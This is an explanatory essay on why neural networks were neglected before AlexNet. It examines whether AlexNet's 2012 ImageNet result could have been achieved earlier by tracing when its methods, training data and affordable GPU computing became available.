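# The neglect of neural networks before 2012 and whether cheap gains in AI sat unused

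## Neural networks before 2012 and the question of idle gains

AlexNet is a computer program that names the objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 they entered it in the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and it won by a wide margin. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. At the time, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks. Within a year or two, most of the field had switched to them.

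Little of this looked new or expensive. The basic design was more than twenty years old. Krizhevsky trained the network on two graphics cards made for video games, in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to the historian Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Could somebody have done the same thing in 2008, or in 2002, and if so, why did nobody do it?

### How a neural network reads a digit

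Handwritten digits are the easiest introduction because researchers tested every method that matters here on them. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) assembled 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing, written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so a program receives 784 brightness values and must identify which of the ten digits they show.

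The simplest learning program computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. It has 7,850 adjustable numbers, and it got 12% of the test digits wrong. It is limited because a single dark pixel is weak evidence, since it might belong to a 3 or an 8. A neural network therefore puts one or more layers of simple units between the pixels and the answers. Each of these hidden units multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through a curve that keeps it within bounds. The connection strengths are the network's parameters. With one layer of 300 hidden units, the error rate in LeCun and colleagues' tests fell to 4.7%.

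Training means finding good values for the parameters, and backpropagation is the method that works out how each one should change. Suppose an untrained network receives a picture of a 2. The output unit for "2" should give 1 but gives 0.3. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, defined the total error as

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the actual output, d is the desired output, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. For each connection, the procedure needs to know how E would move if the connection became slightly stronger. For a connection into the output layer, the chain rule of calculus gives this as a product of three numbers: the miss (y − d), the slope of the unit's curve at that point, which is y(1 − y), and the signal coming up the connection. If that signal is 0.9, the product is −0.7 × 0.21 × 0.9, or about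 −0.13. The minus sign means that a stronger connection would reduce the error, so the procedure strengthens it by a small fraction of that amount.

Hidden units are harder to correct because nobody has specified what their outputs should be. For each hidden unit, backpropagation takes the error signal of every unit it feeds, multiplies each signal by the strength of the connection between them, and adds up the results. That total takes the place of the difference between actual and desired output, and the same calculation is repeated layer by layer back to the pixels. One forward pass and one backward pass give the correction for every parameter, whereas changing the parameters one at a time to measure their effects would take a separate run for each.

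An ordinary network of this kind ignores the layout of the picture, so it would have to learn to detect the top stroke of a 7 separately in every position where it might appear. A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters across the whole picture. LeNet-5, the main network in LeCun and colleagues' paper, begins with six filters that each cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Each filter has 25 connection strengths and one constant, so the six have 156 parameters in total, shared across 122,304 connections. The whole network has about 60,000 parameters. It misread 0.95% of the test digits, or 0.8% when it was also trained on distorted copies of the training images. Training took two to three days on a single processor.

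Its main rival was the support vector machine (SVM), a learning method with a cleaner mathematical theory. An SVM treats each image as a point in a space of many dimensions and looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest gap. That search has a definite best answer. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that backpropagation is not guaranteed to find the best answer, but in their experience it rarely got stuck on a poor one. An ordinary SVM misread 1.4% of the same digits. LeCun and colleagues thought this remarkable because the method has no built-in knowledge of pictures and would do just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. A refined version reached 0.8%, so on accuracy alone the digit tests gave little reason to prefer one method to the other. But SVMs needed far more computation. The ordinary SVM took about 14 million multiplications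 and additions to read one digit and the refined version about twice that, while LeNet-5 took roughly 400,000.

Recognizing photographs takes far more arithmetic than recognizing digits. LeNet-5 took in 1,024 numbers per image and went through its 60,000 training images twenty times. AlexNet took in 150,528 numbers per image, had 60 million parameters, and went through 1.2 million images about ninety times. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics processors, or GPUs. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw video game scenes, which requires many simple calculations at once, as does most of the work in training a neural network. Each of Krizhevsky's GPUs had 512 small processing units working in parallel, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

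Scoring also differs between digits and photographs. A photograph may show several things, but the contest's organisers gave each photograph only one label. The usual measure is therefore top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. With 1,000 categories, random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

### From the perceptron to AlexNet

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, publicly presented the perceptron, an electronic neural network for recognising images such as letters. It had only one layer of adjustable connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that networks this shallow cannot do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether a row of on-off signals is symmetrical about its middle. No single signal is evidence either way, so a weighted sum of the signals cannot give the answer. Rumelhart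 and colleagues later trained a network with two hidden units to do this task. Adding layers was the obvious remedy, but researchers had no good way to train them, and Hsu writes that most of the AI field had rejected neural networks by the early 1970s.

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014), a historical survey, dates the missing procedure, backpropagation, to the 1960s and 1970s and its first use on neural networks to 1981. The 1986 paper made it popular, and a wave of enthusiasm followed. Yann LeCun, who had independently found a variant of the method, moved to Bell Labs in 1988 and built convolutional networks for reading handwriting. Banks were using his technology on cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than a tenth of cheques deposited in the United States.

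Interest then declined again. Networks with many layers proved difficult to train, attempts to use them on larger and more complex images went badly, and from the mid-1990s much of the research moved to SVMs and similar methods. The Understanding AI history describes an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 that left the writer thinking neural networks were a backwater.

Neural networks were out of favour, but some groups kept working on them, including Schmidhuber's. He lists a run of competition wins for neural networks from 2009 onwards. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory had trained on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests. These contests used smaller collections of images, and Hsu judges that the wins did not change the field's direction.

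The larger collection, ImageNet, had been available since 2009, when Fei-Fei Li and her students released it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 labelled images by August 2014. The contest, on a subset of those images, began in 2010. SVM-based programs won the first two rounds, with top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 the best program without a neural network had a top-5 error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, while AlexNet had an error of 15.3%.

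The 15.3% error rate slightly overstates the method's performance. It came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all of ImageNet, a much larger set of images than the contest's own (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Five networks without the extra data gave 16.4%, and one network alone gave 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

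### What "available" means

Accounts of the long delay tend to mix together inadequate chips, high costs and mistaken beliefs, which are different obstacles and need not have disappeared in the same year. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the networks of the 1980s had lacked "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", but also that many researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks were too hard to train. According to the Understanding AI history, LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s, because no chip was powerful enough and collecting the images would have been hugely expensive. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, begin with the cost of the relevant computations, which by their figures fell by a factor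 of trillions over fifty years. They call that explanation incomplete and then discuss errors that were common among researchers.

An idle gain is an improvement whose inputs exist, whose cost is small beside its value, and which nobody takes. To decide whether AlexNet's result was one, and from what date, it helps to split the word "available" into three tests:

1. Existence. Could someone have produced the result with the methods, computers and labelled data then in existence?
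2. Price. Could they have done it for a sum that an ordinary laboratory or company would pay?
3. Foresight. Could someone have known beforehand that it was worth trying?

The existence test can be read strictly or loosely. LeCun and colleagues remark that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than were available, so nobody even considered it. On the strict reading, LeNet-5 fails the test for 1989 because the data were not available. On the loose reading, someone could have gathered and labelled more digits, and the cost of doing so counts under price.

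People usually quote the five to six days it took to train one AlexNet network. But the winning entry combined seven networks, and Krizhevsky had spent about a year adjusting and retraining before he had a design that beat the competition. Finding that design required the failed runs as well as the final one, which is all that someone who already had the design would need.

Whether people could have foreseen a gain depends on the evidence they had at the time, not on what happened later. LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits and concluded that still more data would improve its accuracy. In 1998 that was a good reason to collect more digits, but a much weaker reason to expect the same design to work on photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The definition of an idle gain also doesn't require foresight, so a gain can lie idle for years without anyone having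 been foolish.

An invented case shows how a gain can pass one test and fail the others. In 1995 a postal service sorts letters with a program that misreads 3 digits in 100. A much larger network, trained on two million digits, would misread only 1 in 100. The gain passes the existence test because the method is in print, the service has the labelled digits on file from years of manual sorting, and the national weather office owns a supercomputer that could finish the training in a month. It fails on price, since a month on that machine costs $5 million and the better program would save $400,000 a year, so the service would need more than twelve years to earn the money back. It also fails on foresight, because nobody has ever trained a network that large, and the error rate did not move when the service's engineers last doubled the size of theirs. An engineer who turns the idea down in 1995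 is making a sound decision. By 2005 the same computation costs $5,000, and the gain is idle from then until somebody runs the experiment, even if nothing published in the meantime has given them a reason to.

One argument for gradual AI progress assumes that competitors take easy gains quickly, leaving no large jump for a single team to make. AlexNet's result would count against that assumption if it had been easy to achieve for years before 2012, but would fit it well if it had become practical only shortly before then.

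## The methods inside AlexNet and when each was known

AlexNet could have won in an earlier year only if somebody then knew how to build it. Researchers publish their methods, so this part of the existence test is easier to date than the parts about computers and images.

### From pixels to a label

Krizhevsky's program shrank each photograph, cropped it to 256 by 256 pixels and gave the network a patch of 224 by 224. The first convolutional layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours. The network moves each filter across the patch four pixels at a time and computes how well it matches the pixels at each of 55 by 55 positions. This produces 96 grids of numbers, one per filter, showing where each filter's pattern occurs. After training, most of these filters responded to edges at a particular angle or to blobs of colour.

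A pooling step then shrinks each grid to 27 by 27 positions. It slides a 3 by 3 window over the grid in steps of two and keeps only the largest number in each window, which loses some detail about where each pattern was. The second convolutional layer applies 256 filters to these grids, so it responds to combinations of edges and colours, and another pooling step reduces the grids to 13 by 13. The third, fourth and fifth convolutional layers have 384, 384 and 256 filters. A last pooling step leaves 256 grids of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers.

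Three fully connected layers turn those numbers into a label. Each unit receives every signal from the layer below. The first two layers have 4,096 units each, and the last has 1,000, one for each category. A formula then converts the last layer's 1,000 totals into probabilities.

AlexNet's layer sizes give 61.0 million parameters and about 659,000 units, which agrees with the rounded figures of 60 million and 650,000 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The fully connected layers hold 96% of the parameters. The paper says that no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of the total, but the third holds about 1.5%.

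The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one of Krizhevsky's graphics cards, so he put half of the filters on each of two cards. To save time, the cards exchange signals only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer take input from both cards, while those in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from their own card.

LeNet-5, LeCun's digit reader of 1998, follows the same plan on a smaller scale. It has six filters, a pooling layer, sixteen filters, another pooling layer, 120 filters, 84 fully connected units and ten outputs. LeCun and colleagues counted seven layers because they included the pooling layers, but AlexNet's way of counting gives five. LeNet-5's 60,000 parameters are about a thousandth of AlexNet's. The partial wiring between AlexNet's two cards also has a precedent in LeNet-5, where most of the sixteen filters take input from only some of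 the six grids below them, partly to limit the number of connections.

LeNet-5 differs in kind from AlexNet in only a few ways. Its pooling layers take averages instead of the largest value, its units use a curve that flattens at both ends, and it has no dropout, a method for preventing a network from memorising its training images. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described AlexNet as basically a convolutional network of the kind LeCun's group had been developing for many years, with a few novelties.

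### The older ingredients and the small ones

Kunihiko Fukushima published a network with convolution and pooling in 1980, but he had no method, such as backpropagation, for training all its layers together. LeCun's group combined convolution with backpropagation in 1989. The AlexNet paper has no test of what convolution or backpropagation added, because the network could not exist without both.

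Krizhevsky and colleagues reported how much each of several smaller ingredients reduced error. They used the images of the 2010 contest and gave both top-5 error and top-1 error, the share of images for which the program's first guess is wrong. AlexNet's top-1 error was 37.5%, which was 8.2 percentage points lower than the 45.7% of the best earlier published method.

| Ingredient | Points off top-1 error | Points off top-5 error |
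|---|---|---|
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
| Two cards, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the guesses for ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random shifts of colour during training | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping pooling windows | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Response normalisation, which resembles a method from 2009, reduces a unit's output when other filters respond strongly at the same spot. Together with overlapping pooling windows, it lowered the error rate by less than two percentage points, so a team without either could still have won the 2012 ImageNet contest comfortably.

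Training on altered copies of images, known as data augmentation, was also well established. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 shifted, stretched and slanted digits to their 60,000 originals. Krizhevsky cut random patches from each photograph and mirrored them, which in principle multiplies the number of training images by 2,048, though the copies are so similar that they help far less than that many new photographs would. The AlexNet paper reports that without these patches the network overfits, learning its training images too closely and doing poorly on new ones, and that the team would have had to use a much smaller network, but gives no error rate for training without them.

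Weight initialisation is the choice of connection strengths from which training starts. If they are too small, signals shrink as they pass through the layers. A unit in AlexNet's second layer adds up 1,200 signals. With random strengths of typical size 0.01, the total is about a third as large as a single signal (√1,200 × 0.01 ≈ 0.35), and after several such layers very little is left. In 1989 LeCun's group set the starting range of each unit according to its number of inputs. Krizhevsky used a single range for the whole network and gave the units in some layers a constant extra input of 1 so that they would start out active. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced dropout, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues wrote that they tried different ranges until one worked, usually within a few attempts. Neither that paper nor the AlexNet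 paper measures how much the choice mattered, but a team in 1995 would have had a method for making it.

### Rectified linear units

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of a unit's curve at every layer the signal passes through. For the S-shaped curve used in 1986, that slope is y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output, and it is never more than 0.25. Over AlexNet's seven hidden layers, these slopes alone would shrink the signal to at most 0.25⁷, or about 1/16,000 of its original size, so the lowest layers would hardly learn unless large connection strengths made up the loss. The related tanh curve, which LeNet-5 used, has a slope of up to 1 in the middle but also goes flat at both ends.

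A rectified linear unit outputs its total input x if x is positive and zero otherwise, which is written max(0, x). Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the error signal passes through without shrinking.

AlexNet's activation function, the rectified linear unit, was not new. Neuroscientists had long proposed something like it, according to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and a few artificial networks had used it. AlexNet's paper cites 2010 work by Vinod Nair and Hinton as its source. A 2011 paper by Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that the function made deep networks surprisingly easy to train.

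Krizhevsky and colleagues tested rectified units on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. A four-layer convolutional network reached a training error of 25% six times faster with rectified units than with tanh. In the slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they labelled tanh "very bad (slow to train)". If the same factor held for AlexNet, each run of five or six days would have taken a month or more with tanh. The team acknowledged in the paper that they could not have experimented with such large networks with the slower units.

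A later experiment tested the choice of curve on ImageNet, which is very different from CIFAR-10. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) retrained a network of AlexNet's type many times on the photographs, shrunk to 128 pixels, changing one thing at a time. With rectified units, its first guess was right for 47.1% of images, compared with 40.1% with tanh. With the 1986 logistic curve, it never began to learn. Halving the network's width lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, so the choice of curve mattered at least as much as a large difference in size.

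A loss of seven points is close to AlexNet's whole lead over earlier methods. Some of that loss may only reflect slower learning, because every network in the comparison had the same number of training steps. Rectified units were also one of several remedies. When Mishkin and colleagues added batch normalisation, a 2015 method that rescales the signals between layers, the network with the 1986 curve reached 47.5%.

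### Dropout

AlexNet had about fifty parameters for every training image, so it could fit its training set in many ways, most of which would fail on new pictures. Dropout reduces this overfitting by switching off each hidden unit with probability one half every time the network processes a training image. Because a unit can't depend on particular other units being present, it has to learn something useful by itself. In testing, all the units stay on and the network halves their outputs to compensate. AlexNet used dropout in its first two fully connected layers, which roughly doubled the number of training steps it needed.

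Hinton and colleagues published dropout in July 2012, a few months before the contest. They explained it as building on the older practice of averaging the answers of many separately trained models, which reduces errors. Statisticians had a standard method for this from 1996, but training many large networks takes a lot of computation. Dropout in effect trains a huge number of networks that share their connection strengths, with about as much computation as training two.

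On the ImageNet photographs of 2010, their network had a top-1 error of 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best method without a neural network had an error of 45.7%, so in the summer of 2012 the network needed dropout to beat the established methods. The team left large fully connected layers out of the version without dropout because they made its results worse. The gain of 6.2 points therefore includes the benefit of the bigger network that dropout made possible. Other changes lowered the error further that year. An early abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a top-1 error of 39.7%, and the final version gives 37.5%.

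### Pretraining, which AlexNet did without

In 2006 the best-known answer to the difficulty of training deep networks was unsupervised pretraining, which AlexNet does not use. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a version of it that year, and it helped to revive interest in deep networks, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). The first layer learns, without labels, to produce signals from which the original picture can be reconstructed. The second layer then learns to do the same for the first layer's signals, and so on upwards. Labels are used only once all the layers are in place, when backpropagation makes small corrections throughout the network.

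Researchers had good reasons to think pretraining was necessary. Sepp Hochreiter had shown in 1991 that error signals fade exponentially with the number of layers, and in experiments deep networks seemed to do no better than shallow ones. Pretraining gave backpropagation a starting point from which small corrections were enough. It also used unlabelled pictures, which were plentiful, when labelled ones were scarce.

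In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether plain deep networks failed or just needed more training. They trained ordinary networks without convolution, using tanh units, small random starting weights and backpropagation alone, on digits that the program deformed differently for each pass. The networks had two to nine hidden layers and up to 12.1 million parameters. The best one misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best pretrained convolutional network. Even the network with nine hidden layers misread only 0.44%.

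The best network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card that ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without the card, the same run would have taken more than six months. But a much weaker result would have refuted the belief that such networks could not learn. Cireşan and colleagues report that their networks got below 1% error in under two hours. That would have taken about 80 hours on a desktop processor of the time, so the experiment was feasible without a graphics card.

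These networks had neither rectified units nor a special way of choosing their starting values, so for digits, computing power and a constant supply of altered images must have been enough to replace pretraining. For photographs, AlexNet added rectified units and 1.2 million labelled images. Krizhevsky and colleagues started from random values and skipped pretraining "to simplify our experiments", though they still expected it to help. Bengio and colleagues now consider pretraining much less relevant to getting deep networks to train, but say it remained very important for learning from large amounts of unlabelled text.

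### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the convolutional network that LeCun's group had published in 1989, providing a test of how much the later methods would have helped on early hardware. The network had 9,760 parameters and about 1,000 units, and was trained on 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. The original training run took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original digits appear to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from LeCun's 1998 collection to the same size. The rebuilt network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper.

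Karpathy then added later methods one after another, keeping the number of training digits the same. A different way of scoring the outputs during training removed every error on the training digits but left 87 on the test digits. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters reduced the test errors to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, with 60 passes through the data instead of 23, reduced them to 43. Dropout and rectified units, with 80 passes, reduced them to 32. Together, the later methods cut the errors by about 60%. The final version would have taken almost 12 days to train on the 1989 workstation, which was feasible for a laboratory willing to wait.

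More data helped the original design too. Training it on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many, cut the errors from 82 to 54 without any new methods. Adding the new methods as well cut them to 24. Karpathy concluded that collecting more digits would have been an effective way to improve the system in 1989, although someone would have had to pay for the labels. Training would also have taken about three months on the workstation, because the larger run made 100 passes through the data and needed about 30 times the original computation.

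### What an earlier team would have lacked

A team in 1995 could have used backpropagation, convolution, pooling and workable initial weights. By 2000, it could also have learned from LeCun and colleagues' paper how to make extra training images from existing ones. Pretraining was available in 2006, but the team would not have needed it. In all three years, it would have lacked dropout and evidence that rectified units make deep networks fast to train.

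In 1995 nobody could easily have tested the value of rectified units, because their benefit shows up in larger networks. Karpathy found that swapping them into the 1989 network made no substantial difference, so a researcher who tried them on a network of that size would have had no reason to keep them. By 2006 researchers could probably have trained a network large enough to show the benefit. Hinton and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network in 90 minutes on one graphics card, and even a machine a hundred times slower could have done so in about six days.

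Nobody had thought of dropout. It takes a few lines of code, and Karpathy's version would have run on LeCun's workstation in under two weeks. The drop from 43 errors to 32 is small and may be partly luck, so on its own it is weak evidence that anyone would have noticed the benefit. Hinton and colleagues found a clearer effect in larger networks without convolution, where dropout in the hidden layers cut the errors on 10,000 test digits from 160 to about 130.

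Suppose a team with only the methods of 2006 had been given AlexNet's images and graphics cards. Without dropout, the Toronto network of summer 2012 had a top-1 error of 48.6%, and tanh units would probably have added several points. The team would have lost to the best hand-designed system, which had an error of 45.7%, although that system dates from 2011 and hand-designed systems in 2006 were presumably weaker. More computation could have made up some of the difference. Training for six times as long might have offset the slower tanh units, and averaging several separately trained networks gives part of the benefit of dropout. The lack of these methods therefore did not rule out the result before 2010, but the team would have needed several times as much computation.

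## When the computing power became affordable

Whether an earlier team could have paid for the extra computation depends on how much arithmetic AlexNet took and what arithmetic cost at the time.

### How much arithmetic AlexNet took

Each of Krizhevsky's two cards, Nvidia's GTX 580, had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. At peak speed for a whole training run of five and a half days, or 475,200 seconds, the two cards would have performed

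2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,200 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The true figure must be lower, because a card reaches its peak speed only while all of its processing units are busy, and they are often idle until data arrives from memory. The fraction of peak speed that a program achieves is called its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports utilisation of 30% to 75% for convolutional networks that the group ran on single GPUs.

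OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's computation in two ways. One multiplies the peak figure by an assumed utilisation of 33%, which gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The other counts operations. The forward pass for one image takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. Training triples this, because the backward pass adds two calculations of about the same size, one for the error signals and one for the corrections to the parameters. Over ninety passes through 1.2 million images, OpenAI's count comes to 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The second method doesn't depend on any assumption about the cards, so the close match is good evidence that they ran at about a third of their peak. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives a later count, which comes to 5.3 × 10¹⁷ if a multiplication and an addition count as two operations.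 A round 5 × 10¹⁷ is accurate enough for what follows.

### The same sum for older machines

The number of chips needed for a training run is

N = F / (u × R × T)

where F is the total training FLOP, u is the utilisation, R is one chip's peak speed and T is the training time in seconds. With AlexNet's own figures the formula gives 2.0 cards, as it should.

In November 2006 Nvidia released the GeForce 8800 GTX, at about $600. It had 128 processing units, each able to do a multiplication and an addition 1.35 billion times a second, for a peak of about 0.35 trillion FLOP per second. With the same utilisation and training time,

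N = (5 × 10¹⁷) / (0.33 × 0.35 × 10¹² × 475,200) ≈ 9.

Nine of the older cards would have cost about $5,400. Two GTX 580s cost about $600, based on Epoch AI's price of around $300 each. A team could have trained the network in 17 days on three of the older cards, or in 50 days on one. But to complete Krizhevsky's year of experiments in the same time, a team would have needed all nine cards for the whole year.

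Ordinary processors were far more expensive for this work. A desktop computer of 2000 ran at about 1 gigahertz and could do at most four operations per clock cycle, or 4 billion FLOP per second. OpenAI assumes 17% utilisation for ordinary processors. On those figures, one run would have taken about 1,500 computers five and a half days, or one computer 23 years. At $1,000 each, the computers would have cost $1.5 million.

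Some government laboratories had enough computing power even earlier. Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia National Laboratories, which used it to simulate nuclear weapons. In 1997 ASCI Red had more than 9,000 processors, several hundred gigabytes of memory and a peak of about 1.8 trillion FLOP per second, which was higher than the peak of a single one of Krizhevsky's cards. At 17% utilisation it would have trained AlexNet in 19 days. It cost around $50 million, so over a four-year working life, 19 days of use would have accounted for about $640,000 of that. A year of Krizhevsky's experiments would have taken it more than three years.

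| Machine | Year | Peak speed (billion FLOP per second) | Number needed for a 5.5-day run | Rough price of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1,800 | 3.4 | $170 million |
| Desktop computer, 1 gigahertz | 2000 | 4 | 1,500 | $1.5 million |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 350 | 9 | $5,400 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | 2008 | 620 | 5 | $3,000 |
| GeForce GTX 580 | 2012 | 1,580 | 2 | $600 |

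The necessary computing power existed by 1997. Its price fell by a factor of almost 300 between 2000 and late 2006, largely because of the switch from CPUs to GPUs.

### Why the older machines would have done worse than this

Peak speeds overstate what early hardware could do, as measurements from 2005 show. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on LeCun's digits. Their 3-gigahertz processor handled 89 images a second. Each image takes about 4.7 million FLOP, so the processor ran at 0.4 billion FLOP per second, or 0.9 billion with a mathematics library that Intel had tuned for it. Their best usable graphics card reached about 1.4 billion. At that rate, one card would have taken 11 years to train AlexNet. A larger network would have run at a higher rate, because theirs was small and they updated it after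 every image, which uses a GPU inefficiently. The measurements still suggest that the estimate of 1,500 desktop computers for 2000 should be closer to 3,400.

Memory was a second problem. Krizhevsky's training program had to store three numbers for each parameter: its current value, the latest correction and a running average of past corrections. At four bytes each, the numbers for AlexNet's 61 million parameters take up 732 megabytes before the program loads any images. A GeForce 8800 GTX from 2006 had 768 megabytes, and a typical desktop computer in 2000 had 128. Nine of the 2006 cards together had slightly more memory than Krizhevsky's two cards, but each could have held only part of the network, and the parts would have had to exchange signals at every step.

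Those exchanges were slow. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, timed the multiplication of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a GPU. It took 20 milliseconds, of which 0.5% was spent on arithmetic and the rest on moving the numbers on and off the card. They dealt with this by keeping all the parameters on one card permanently, which works only if the network fits. Nine cards would also have needed several computers, and Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2010 that delays between machines made it hard to spread this kind of training over a cluster.

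A smaller network would have avoided much of this. In Mishkin and colleagues' tests, halving the width of an AlexNet-like network reduced its accuracy by less than AlexNet's lead over earlier methods. Halving the width of every layer leaves about a quarter as many connections between most layers, and reduces most of the arithmetic and memory by the same proportion. If halving the full-sized AlexNet reduced accuracy by a similar amount, the smaller version might still have come out slightly ahead of earlier methods, and two or three graphics cards from 2006 could have trained it in under a week.

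### With the recipes of 2019

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation later designs need to match AlexNet. They trained a series of networks on the ImageNet photographs, stopped each one when it reached the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, and counted the operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed the fewest operations, 44 times fewer than AlexNet. It took 4 passes through the images, compared with AlexNet's 90, and did about half as much arithmetic per image.

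The saving came in steps. GoogLeNet, from 2014, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but learned so much faster that it needed 4.3 times less computation to train. Hernandez and Brown credit the later gains to sparser connections, batch normalisation, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, a better match between the size of the network and the task, and automatic searches for good designs. They call these attributions impressions because they didn't test each change separately.

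AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP divided by 44 is about 1.1 × 10¹⁶. One GeForce 8800 GTX could have done that in little more than a day. In 2000 it would have taken 35 desktop computers five and a half days, at a cost of about $35,000, or one computer about six months. ASCI Red would have taken ten hours. In this sense there was a hardware overhang by 2000, meaning that existing computing power would have given a large jump once someone applied the right method.

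A factor of 44 is probably too high for dating the overhang. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if Krizhevsky had stopped there, the factor would be 30. The count also measures operations, not time. Sparse designs do less arithmetic but tend to leave more of a chip's units waiting for data, so an old card would have gained less than the count implies. The count covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the computation used in the automatic search through many designs that produced EfficientNet. The best of the networks that Hernandez and Brown don't credit to such a search needed 25 times less computation than AlexNet.

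The larger objection is that nobody in 2000 had the recipe. Researchers worked it out between 2012 and 2019 by repeatedly training networks of AlexNet's size or larger, on chips much faster than Krizhevsky's. Some of it consists of settings that nobody could have derived on paper. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the schedule by which the corrections shrink during training often made a network two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy. Finding such a setting takes many attempts, and on a desktop computer of 2000 each attempt would have taken six months, even with everything else already right. The 44-fold result therefore shows what the machines of 2000 could physically do, but it is very little evidence of what a researcher could have achieved with them.

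A team in 2007, limited to the methods of its time, would have needed more computation than Krizhevsky did. With tanh units, which train more slowly, it might have needed nine GeForce 8800 GTX cards for a month per run, or about 55 cards to finish in under a week. The 55 cards would have cost about $33,000, a serious sum for a university laboratory but not for a company.

### Neural networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

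Researchers had been running neural networks on graphics cards for eight years when AlexNet won. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a card's drawing functions to multiply matrices. They stored the connection strengths and the inputs as two textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects, and had the card fill a rectangle covering the whole screen. Each pixel's colour was the weighted sum for one unit and one input. Their network searched pictures for text, and it ran 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro than on the computer's processor. Converting the inputs into textures took nearly nine-tenths of the card's time. Oh and Jung used the card only to run a trained network, not to train one.

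Steinkraus and colleagues did train a network on a graphics card the following year, using about twenty small drawing programs. An ATI card was up to seven times faster than their basic processor code, but it stored each number with only 24 bits. Training adds up many tiny corrections, and so many of them were lost to rounding that the finished network made about twice as many errors. An Nvidia card with 32-bit numbers was as accurate as the processor and 3.3 times faster. Intel's tuned library made the processor 2.2 times faster, so the Nvidia card was only about 1.5 times as fast as a processor running that library. Neither ATI nor Nvidia had published the details of its memory system, so the three researchers had to guess how to write faster code.

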